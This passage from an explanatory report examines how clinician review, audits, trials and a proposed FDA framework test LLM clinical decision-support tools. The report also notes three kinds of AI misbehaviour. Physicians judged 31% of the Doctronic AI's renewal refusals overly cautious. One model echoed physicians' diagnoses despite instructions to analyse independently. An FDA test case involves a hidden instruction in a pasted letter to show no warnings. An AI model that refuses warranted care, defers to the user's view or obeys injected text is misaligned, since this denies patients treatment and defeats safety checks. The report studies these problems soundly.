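With a less accurate system, the balance could reverse. It also depends on the severity of the errors, since one accepted recommendation for co-trimoxazole in a patient on warfarin can do more harm than many missed suggestions to order a urine culture.

### Why omissions and rare errors get through

A false statement gives the reviewer something to check. If a draft plan wrongly lists a penicillin allergy, a clinician can look for it in the record. But to notice that a plan fails to arrange a blood test, the clinician has to think of the test independently, which is much of the work the software was supposed to save. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks identical to a complete one. Most severe errors on NOHARM were omissions, so review is weakest against the most common kind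 of severe error.

In the example tool, an omission is a missing warning. The maker could measure the danger by giving draft notes with planted errors to three groups of clinicians: one without the tool, one with a working tool, and one with a faulty tool that misses some of the errors. If clinicians without the tool catch 60% of the errors that the faulty tool misses, and clinicians using the faulty tool catch 45% of them, reliance on the tool accounts for the 15-point difference.

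Rare errors are hard to catch because checking so seldom finds one. Suppose each check takes two minutes. If half the outputs are wrong, as in the flawed half of the Pakistani trial, the clinician finds an error every four minutes on average. If one in 500 is wrong, finding an error takes nearly 17 hours. A clinician who stops checking after weeks without finding anything is responding sensibly to experience, but will miss the next error.

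Some evidence suggests that reviewers can cope with rare errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%), and pathologists harmfully adopted a wrong prediction in only 12 observations. That model was not an LLM, and the pathologists could compare each prediction with the tissue. A clinician reading plausible advice from an LLM often has no equally direct way to check it.

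### Would patients be safer without the reviewer?

Some critics go further and argue that human review makes good AI worse. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla make this case in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026). They expect AI alone to surpass both physicians and physicians using AI at tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests. Emanuel worries that doctors will make mistakes when they overrule AI (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026).

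The argument can be written as a simple condition. Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If 10% of a model's answers are wrong and the clinician corrects half of them, review reduces errors as long as the clinician changes fewer than about 5.6% of the right answers to wrong ones. If only 1% are wrong and the clinician still corrects half, the limit is about 0.5%. As the model improves, the clinician has to be much more careful about overruling it.

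The counts that Chanda and colleagues published make it possible to check this condition:

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so physicians would have done better by copying every answer than they actually did (82.6%). They corrected 31 of CORA's wrong answers but replaced 67 of its right answers with wrong ones.

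This supports Emanuel and Khosla, but only for written questions where the physician and the software have the same information. In a clinic, the doctor may see that the patient is pale or know that she stopped taking a drug last week. The count also treats all errors as equal, so a reviewer who spoiled 67 minor decisions and prevented 31 deaths would appear to have done more harm than good. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, objects that much of the evidence comes from simulated patients and measures task performance rather than patients' health. He cites a trial in Kenya in which an LLM improved documentation but did not reduce treatment failures.

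Human review can also work well. *For the record* reports that review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether a patient with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

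Other critics want to strengthen oversight. In *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that review is more symbolic reassurance than protection, because clinicians lack the conditions they need to question the software's output. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four such conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene.

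The evidence justifies counting clinician review as a partial control. A maker that relies on review in its safety case should measure, in visits of normal length, how many of the product's own errors clinicians catch and how much good advice they reject.

### What improves the review

A common recommendation is to show the AI's advice only after the clinician has reached a judgement. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tool to Teammate* with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who formed their own view first scored 82%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources alone. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant overall, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

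None of the advice was deliberately wrong, so the trial can't show whether forming an opinion first protects clinicians from bad advice. Doing so may still help with omissions, because a clinician who has already written down a blood test can see that the AI left it out.

The physicians' answers also influenced the model. In a sample of cases where it had received a physician's answers, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't received them, even though it had been instructed to analyse the case independently first. The example tool reads the clinician's plan, so it could likewise agree with a plan it should question. Its maker could have the model list concerns from the note alone before the software gives it the plan.

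Visible sources help physicians when the system's advice is right but can mislead them when it is wrong. In the CORA study, physicians who thought a source supported the system's correct answer adopted it 76.9% of the time, against 34% when they saw no support. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in only 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support CORA, and in 23 of 25 if none did. The researchers did not randomly assign good and bad sources, so other differences between the questions may explain some of these gaps. Because a misleading link may be worse than no link, a maker should still test whether each source supports the claim beside it.

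A signal of how far to trust each answer may be more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 72 physicians trained in AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who did not see this information (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

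The result is promising, but the interval is wide and the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The ratings came from three LLMs of different families, so the improvement depends partly on other models detecting the error. If all three make the same error, the light may turn green and make the clinician more confident in the wrong answer.

Limiting alerts to serious warnings should give clinicians more time for each one. If the example tool shows 40 warnings a day and each takes 30 seconds to read, the clinician spends 20 minutes on them. Showing only the five most serious would allow four minutes for each in the same 20 minutes. The tool must then classify severity correctly, because the clinician won't see a dangerous interaction that the tool classifies as minor.

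The Pakistani trial shows that training alone is not enough. However, every participant had been trained, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Practice on cases where the product is known to fail might help more than general lessons about hallucinations.

### Auditing instead of checking every case

Wu and colleagues expect health systems to move from "human-in-the-loop" to "human-on-the-loop" oversight. In the first, a person reviews each output and decides whether to use it. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines the second as an arrangement in which the software acts without prior review and staff check selected cases afterwards. Wu and colleagues argue that reviewing every case is neither scalable nor mentally sustainable when AI produces so many recommendations. An auditor with 100 minutes could spend 30 seconds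 on each of 200 cases or five minutes on each of 20, and might learn more from the 20.

Utah is testing this transition with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. A physician reviews every renewal in the first phase. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. The pharmacy-benefits company Healthesystems instead describes the second phase as a retrospective review of every AI renewal decision for the next 1,000 patients.

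In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The company also reports 97%, but this counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's decisions not to renew overly cautious. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy said in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board nevertheless called for the programme's immediate suspension.

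High agreement is weak evidence if auditors know what the AI recommended, because automation bias can affect them too. A better audit would have them decide each case before seeing the AI's answer.

Small samples can also miss rare dangers. Suppose the AI approves 10,000 renewals, ten of them dangerous, and auditors check a random 10%. The chance that the sample contains none of the ten is about 0.9^10, or 35%. If the auditors recognise only half of the dangerous renewals they see, the chance of finding none rises to about 60%. Checking more of the high-risk cases, such as patients with failing kidneys, would improve the odds. Wu and colleagues suggest using independent AI systems as auditors, which could check every case but may miss the same errors as the first system makes.

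The most serious objection to auditing is that it comes too late for the patient whose case reveals the problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests that checking afterwards may be enough for administrative tasks, but that diagnosis and treatment need stronger controls beforehand. A short delay may be acceptable for a prescription renewal that a pharmacist can still stop, but not for an insulin dose that takes effect within the hour.

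The example tool doesn't act on its own, so the clinic can keep the clinician's review and add an audit. The audit should include visits where the tool gave no warning, because a sample of only its warnings would leave out the woman on warfarin whose interaction it missed.

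## What happens when these systems are tested with real patients?

AI Consult is the closest real counterpart to the example tool. Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, built it into its electronic medical record. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. As an officer fills in the record, GPT-4o reads the notes in the background and returns a green tick, a yellow bell that the officer can open or ignore, or a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

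Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that the timing of the check was hard to get right. Penda first ran it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The team switched to running it whenever the officer moved on from a section of the record. Staff who sat in on visits then noticed that when many officers used the tool at once, its answers came too late to be useful. This delay had not shown up in testing, and engineers had to bring the average wait below three seconds.

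### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly chose about half of the officers at each clinic to use AI Consult. For the others, the tool ran as a shadow deployment and only logged its alerts. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, checked the notes from 5,666 visits for errors. In the main study period, visits with the tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

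These figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool, so many of the errors must have been far less serious than a missed warfarin interaction. The raters also often disagreed. When two of them read the same note, their agreement on whether it contained an error was not far above chance (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Random disagreement of this kind usually obscures a real difference between visits with and without the tool rather than creating a false one.

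A bigger concern is that the raters saw only the notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, and many alerts had asked officers to fill in missing details. A rater can't always tell whether an officer examined the patient more carefully or just wrote more down. The measured benefit was even larger when LLMs did the rating, with 21.5% fewer treatment errors in GPT-4.1's ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because an LLM was also giving the officers feedback on their notes.

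Installing the tool did not change care on its own. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the officer could see the alerts. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached officers and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. A clinic that buys a similar product without this effort may not get the same results. Visits also took longer with the tool, at a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0.

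Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those it reached, 3.8% in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Patients' behaviour may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

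OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, chose the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. Most authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. The raters didn't know which visits involved the tool, so they could not deliberately favour it, but the companies still influenced what the study measured and emphasised.

### A randomised trial that followed patients

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues made patients' health the main outcome. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial.

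Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Family physicians then decided which patients had experienced a treatment failure, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

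Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are therefore compatible with a substantial benefit, no effect or a slight harm.

The notes again improved with the tool. In a blinded review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with it, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The epocrates article *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026) describes these officers as about 70% more likely to record appropriate diagnoses and plans, which confuses odds with probability. If 60% of plans were appropriate without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise the share to 72%, a relative increase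 of only 20%.

Treatments changed less than the notes did. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use, malaria prescriptions, or the diagnosis of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the LLM cost.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw counts slightly favour care without the tool, while the adjusted odds ratio favours the tool. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the most likely cause is that the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. The trial randomised officers, not patients, and some clinics ended up with many more patients in one group than the other. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

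An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 9 of 600 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 31 of 1,100 (2.8%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

Patients do better with the tool at each clinic but worse overall, because most patients treated with it attend clinic A, where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

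The trial's statistical model allows for differences between clinics and between officers, so the adjusted result is the better estimate, but it is still uncertain because each group had about 100 failures. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Slightly more patients had failures in the tool group, but readers could easily take the 23% figure to mean that fewer did.

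In absolute terms, the statistical model estimates five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker support than 14 independent results would be, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's expert panel also reviewed the advice in 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, its most urgent warnings. The panel rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate (3.1% somewhat and 1.1% clearly).

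Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged their decision unjustified in 71.6% of cases. In at least 439 of the 1,000 cases, an officer failed without good reason to fully follow advice rated safe. That is the minimum even if every alert not rated safe and every fully followed alert led to an unjustified decision. The trial therefore measured the effect of a tool whose advice officers often followed only in part, much as physicians did in the NOHARM experiment.

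Like any audit of warnings alone, this review can't show how often the tool missed a dangerous plan.

An earlier version of AI Consult gave harmful advice more often. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu et al., 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 such recommendations ended up in the final notes, even though officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits. But the risk in the officer's original note was fully resolved in 118 visits.

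Penda's own quality team had audited 100 randomly selected cases from this version and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, an audit of that size would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding none. The two groups of reviewers must therefore have applied different standards or seen different kinds of output. A clinic that receives a vendor's internal audit should ask what counted as harmful and have outside clinicians review a sample.

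### What "no safety signal" can rule out

In the randomised trial, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or were admitted to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.30 to 1.94), so the true odds of death or admission with the tool could be anywhere from 70% lower to nearly twice as high. Independent reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the tool.

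The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe. Agweyu and colleagues also call it safe in their abstract, but later caution that the lack of an observed difference is not evidence of equal safety, because the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms.

The trial does show that frequent serious harm is unlikely. If the tool seriously harmed one patient in 500, we would expect about nine cases among the 4,693 patients in its group. But if it seriously harmed one in 1,600, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases in a group that size. At that rate, the tool would seriously harm 250 patients a year over Penda's 400,000 annual visits.

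This calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise when the tool contributed to a harm. When the tool fails to raise an alert, the harm appears to come from the officer's plan. In Korom and colleagues' study, for example, no staff safety report described advice that created a new risk, but in three cases the tool failed to suggest a safer course. In one of these, a woman in early pregnancy received a drug she should not have had.

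Two patients in those reports died. One was a young adult with chest pain whose officer did not have access to the tool. The tool was running silently in the background and had logged several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with low blood oxygen in the tool group. The tool had issued red alerts recommending oxygen, but this was early in the rollout, when alerts did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them. These deaths suggest that the tool could save lives, but only if its alerts reach the clinician.

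### Physicians who had examined the patients saw little improvement

The Penda studies evaluated care plans from notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) also used assessments from physicians who had examined the same patients. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw patients and drafted care plans. An LLM commented on each draft, and the health worker could revise it. The researchers therefore had a plan from before the feedback and one from after it for each patient.

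A physician then examined the patient independently and provided treatment, so the LLM's advice never affected anyone's care. The physician rated both of the health worker's plans, usually that evening or the next day, without being told which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients and reported that the LLM helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The physicians saw much less benefit. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the rate was only 0.9 percentage points lower in the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, while the number of tests with little clinical value rose from 8 to about 10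 per 100 patients.

Three academic physicians reviewed the written records of 59 of these patients and were much more positive. The table shows how the LLM's feedback changed each group's ratings of the same patients' plans, in percentage points:

| Change after LLM feedback | Academic physicians who read the records | Physicians who examined the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
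| Plans with a risk of short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Plans with a risk of long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |
| Plans rated less harmful than the alternative | +25.4 | −7.1 |

All the changes in the academics' column are statistically significant, and none in the other column are. The researchers selected these 59 patients because the examining physician had given the original plan a high harm rating or had rated the two plans very differently. The figures therefore don't describe ordinary patients, but they show that the result can depend on who does the rating.

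The academics may still have been right. Much of the disagreement seems to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM recommended more care. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may have known more about the long-term risks. Alternatively, the examining physicians may have learned from talking to patients that more aggressive treatment was unlikely to work. The examining physicians were not a perfect standard either, since they did not order tests for most of the urinary infections and cases of anaemia that the study's own testing found.

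The laboratory results were mixed. After the LLM's feedback, health workers dropped 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. The other would have been positive, but the health worker dropped it by mistake after the LLM advised confirming the result before treatment. Health workers also added 27 anaemia tests, only one of which was positive. In the study's broad screening, 11% of patients had anaemia, so 27 patients chosen at random would have included about three. The shortfall could be due to chance with numbers this small, but there is no sign that the LLM's feedback helped identify patients with anaemia.

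The health workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing which of the LLM's suggestions to follow. The LLM suggested 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers followed a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer.

Missing information explains part of the problem. When the researchers replaced the health worker's observations with the physician's and ran the LLM again, its advice on laboratory tests moved closer to the physician's decisions. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from those decisions.

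These findings raise doubts about Penda's error reductions, because Penda's raters had even less information than the academics in Kano, who could also read the physician's note and the test results. If an officer fails to notice that a child is breathing too fast, the note won't mention it. The LLM might then improve the plan for a mild cough, and a rater who reads the same note would give the new plan a better mark. Only someone who examined the child would know that the original plan and the improved one both miss the pneumonia. Penda's improvements may still be real, since the tools, staff and clinics were different, but the Kano study shows why better ratings of written notes need confirmation.

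### In hospitals, doctors may stop using the tool

Evidence from hospitals in high-income countries is still at an early stage. Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel, uses a system called Shaked that analyses emergency patients' data and suggests diagnoses and treatments. Its developers say it has cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes, according to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026). These figures don't show whether patients received better diagnoses or recovered sooner, though faster admission may well help them.

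*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a pilot of the Shaked system in a tertiary hospital. The pilot's design was suited to testing whether the system works in practice, not whether patients do better. Staff integrated it safely, but clinicians used it less and less over the four weeks. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, attributes a similar decline to exhaustion among emergency doctors, who stopped clicking on a tool even though it was accurate.

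Penda had a similar experience with its first version of AI Consult, which officers had to open by clicking a button and used in only about 60% of visits. The current version runs automatically. A hospital that pilots a tool for a few weeks should therefore plot its use by week and by hour of the shift, because an average over the whole pilot can hide a steady decline in use.

### Why better plans may not lead to healthier patients

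In the Penda trial, about 98% of patients had no treatment failure even without the tool. Co-author Alastair Denniston notes in the University of Birmingham's statement that much of primary care deals with conditions that get better on their own. A more accurate diagnosis of a cold makes little difference to how quickly someone recovers.

Many of the remaining failures may have nothing to do with the plan, because some illnesses worsen despite good care. If, hypothetically, a quarter of failures resulted from a bad plan and the tool corrected a third of those plans, failures would fall from 20 to about 18 per 1,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a drop from 20 to 10.

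Penda's clinics also had less room to improve than many others. They already had regular audits and peer review, and an earlier rule-based system had helped raise adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Officers with and without the tool worked in the same buildings and could learn from each other, which would make the two groups more alike. One officer in the earlier study thought colleagues without the tool had started writing better notes too.

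The trial counted treatment failures within 14 days, so it was poorly suited to measure benefits that take longer to appear. Treating high blood pressure, for example, may prevent a stroke years later. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. This one memorable success doesn't show how often such alerts help, but if she had sent him home, he might not have counted as a treatment failure within the 14 days.

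Detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admission and death would take more than 100,000 patients, according to simulations cited by Agweyu and colleagues. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told Michigan Public it would take about 139,000. The researchers and their partners decided not to extend the trial because of the cost and practical difficulty.

An effect too small for the trial to confirm could still matter to patients. The model's estimate is that the tool prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, which would be 2,000 a year across Penda's 400,000 visits. The estimated range runs from preventing 5,200 failures a year to causing 400.

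Researchers can detect effects more easily by studying sicker patients or choosing outcomes that occur more often. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) studied cardiology, a specialty in which they consider timely, accurate management decisive for outcomes. Their randomised trial compared care assisted by AMIE, an experimental medical LLM from Google, with usual care. epocrates suggests that future trials may need to combine several outcomes or measure the process of care. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that outcomes that are easier to attribute to an LLM tend to be less clinically meaningful than outcomes such as death.

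The MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes* is a planned US trial with 1,000 intensive-care patients. Its main outcome is a combined measure of medical errors, which should be more common than deaths. But the trial is unmasked, so the people who judge the errors may know which patients' doctors had the LLM. A reduction in errors would be much more convincing if independent assessors judged them without knowing which group each patient was in, and could check the patient or test results as well as the notes.

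## How much evidence is enough?

No maker could afford a 100,000-patient trial for every product, and an update to the model might make the result obsolete before the trial had finished enrolling patients. Most decisions will have to rest on less, and the usual principle is to require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 is one of the agency's most detailed accounts of how this might work for generative AI, but it is not guidance. The FDA states that it is not proposing policy or setting expectations for future applications, and has not addressed whether it has the legal power to do what it discusses. A maker that followed every suggestion would still have no assurance of clearance. Formal policy may be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*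 (2026). The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the key guidance followed years later.

### The risk grid

The FDA suggests judging each function of a product on two scales: how independently it acts, and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives the four positions on the first scale:

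- *Informational, non-directive:* the software calculates a patient's risk of a future cardiovascular event.
- *Informational, action-directing:* it strongly recommends seeking emergency care.
- *Action-taking, supervised:* it prescribes a drug or starts a set of orders, and a health professional oversees it.
- *Action-taking, fully autonomous:* it does the same with no professional involved.

The second scale runs from limited to severe. In the FDA's examples, which Innolitics reproduces, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit ranks high, although both only provide information. Software that on its own prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

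The same output can rank as higher risk with a different user, because patients may be less able than clinicians to recognise a wrong answer, and generalists less able than specialists. A long conversation can begin with general information and end with instructions, so the FDA is considering judging whole conversations. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency also wants to count errors of too much caution as well as too little, because software that sends everyone to hospital also does harm.

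Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, likens the two scales to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The match is rough because independence affects the chance that somebody catches an error, but not how often the software makes one. Of two tools in the same place on the grid, one could miss 1% of dangerous interactions and the other 20%. A regulator can use the grid to decide how much evidence to ask for, but testing has to establish the failure rate.

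The example tool's several functions belong in different parts of the grid. The FDA has not said how much evidence each part would require, which Covington lists as an open question, so the last column of this table is only an illustration.

| Function | Activity | Harm if wrong | Evidence a careful maker might plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that a routine urine culture is missing | Close to non-directive | Limited | Planted errors, then a run on past notes |
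| Warns about co-trimoxazole with warfarin | Between non-directive and action-directing | Severe | The same, plus a shadow deployment and a simulated clinic in which the tool sometimes fails |
| Urges emergency referral for chest pain | Action-directing | Severe | The same, plus a prospective study |
| Replaces the antibiotic itself (not in the current tool) | Supervised action | Severe | The same, but with a randomised trial before general use |

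The tool is most dangerous when it fails to give a warning, so the maker has to count a missing warning as an output when it judges the possible harm. The users are mostly generalists, which raises the risk level of the interaction warning further. Changing "stop co-trimoxazole" to "consider reviewing co-trimoxazole" should not lower that level, because the clinician would probably respond to both in the same way.

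The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants objective criteria and worked examples, since two makers could classify the same product differently. It also fears that with abrupt boundaries, a small change in how a maker describes a product would lead to a very different regulatory burden, and that makers would then design around the boundary instead of the risk. It objects to ranking every patient-facing function higher, because some only provide material for a later doctor's visit.

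Europe's device classes are already fixed tiers, which depend largely on potential harm and carry legal duties. The FDA's grid gives more weight to independence but carries no duties, and it is unclear how it would fit with the three existing US classes. A maker that sells in both markets could use the grid to plan its tests, but it would still need the European class to know its legal duties.

### An exam modelled on medical training

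Traditional software testing involves running a representative sample of inputs and checking the outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA as writing that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical. Similarly, medical schools cannot test a student on every situation a doctor will meet, so the profession relies on exams, supervised practice and later reassessment.

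The FDA is considering a similar "competency-based" approach, with two kinds of testing before a product goes on sale. *Benchmarking* would test the product without patients, and *clinical confirmation* would check it in real or realistic use. Both would apply to the finished product, not just the foundation model.

Benchmarking has ten elements, and a maker would use those that suit its product's intended use and risk. The descriptions below follow Innolitics, and the last column applies them to the example tool.

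| Group | Element | What to test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | Timely escalation, without false reassurance or needless alarm | The plan for a man with chest pressure is an antacid |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and drift, without refusing proper requests | A pasted letter contains a hidden instruction to show no warnings |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | No false confidence where the evidence is disputed or outdated | Two guidelines disagree about a dose |
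| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, interactions, contraindications, special populations | A patient on warfarin gets co-trimoxazole |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Useful follow-up questions, no premature conclusions | The note omits the kidney function that a dose depends on |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values | A weight in pounds appears as kilograms |
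| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clear wording that is not coercive and does not invite blind trust | Clinicians have a few seconds to understand a warning |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, changed order, long conversations | The note says "her blood thinner" |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy | The same plan comes from clinicians who write differently |
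| Agentic conduct | Safe action | Staying within limits, noticing faulty tools, asking a person before irreversible steps | Not applicable, because the tool takes no actions |

The maker would fix its methods and pass marks before testing. Any expert or LLM judging the answers would have to be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. The FDA also asks whether outside organisations could hold private test sets or run parts of the assessment, according to the law firm WSGR. A common exam would let reviewers compare products directly, but every maker would have an incentive to tune its product to that exam, so private cases would matter even more.

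### Five forms of clinical confirmation

The FDA describes five ways to confirm that a product works in use, and says that not every product would need the last of them. For the example tool, they might look like this:

1. *Retrospective evaluation.* The maker runs the tool on notes from past visits, adding synthetic cases where real ones are scarce.
2. *Shadow deployment.* The tool checks live plans, but clinicians do not see the warnings.
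3. *Standardised patient interactions.* Trained actors play patients in a mock clinic, and clinicians write plans with the tool.
4. *Clinician adjudication.* Clinicians judge the tool's output on real cases, either knowing or not knowing where it came from.
5. *Prospective study.* Clinicians use the tool with real patients and researchers record what happens, sometimes in a randomised trial.

Innolitics presents these in order of increasing rigour and exposure for patients, but the order doesn't show which one answers a particular question. Past notes and a shadow deployment can show what the tool would have told a clinician, but not whether clinicians check less carefully once they have it. The mock clinic can test that, and it lets researchers make the tool fail on purpose without endangering anyone. A small study with actors could therefore be more informative than a large shadow deployment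 for testing the claim that clinicians still check plans that get no warning.

### Compared with what?

A pass mark needs a comparator. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA as suggesting either a panel of qualified clinicians, whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or the median clinician in practice. Either option leaves a choice between generalists and specialists. The agency also asks whether the product should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would get without it. WSGR notes that this could mean unaided judgement, a delayed specialist review or nothing.

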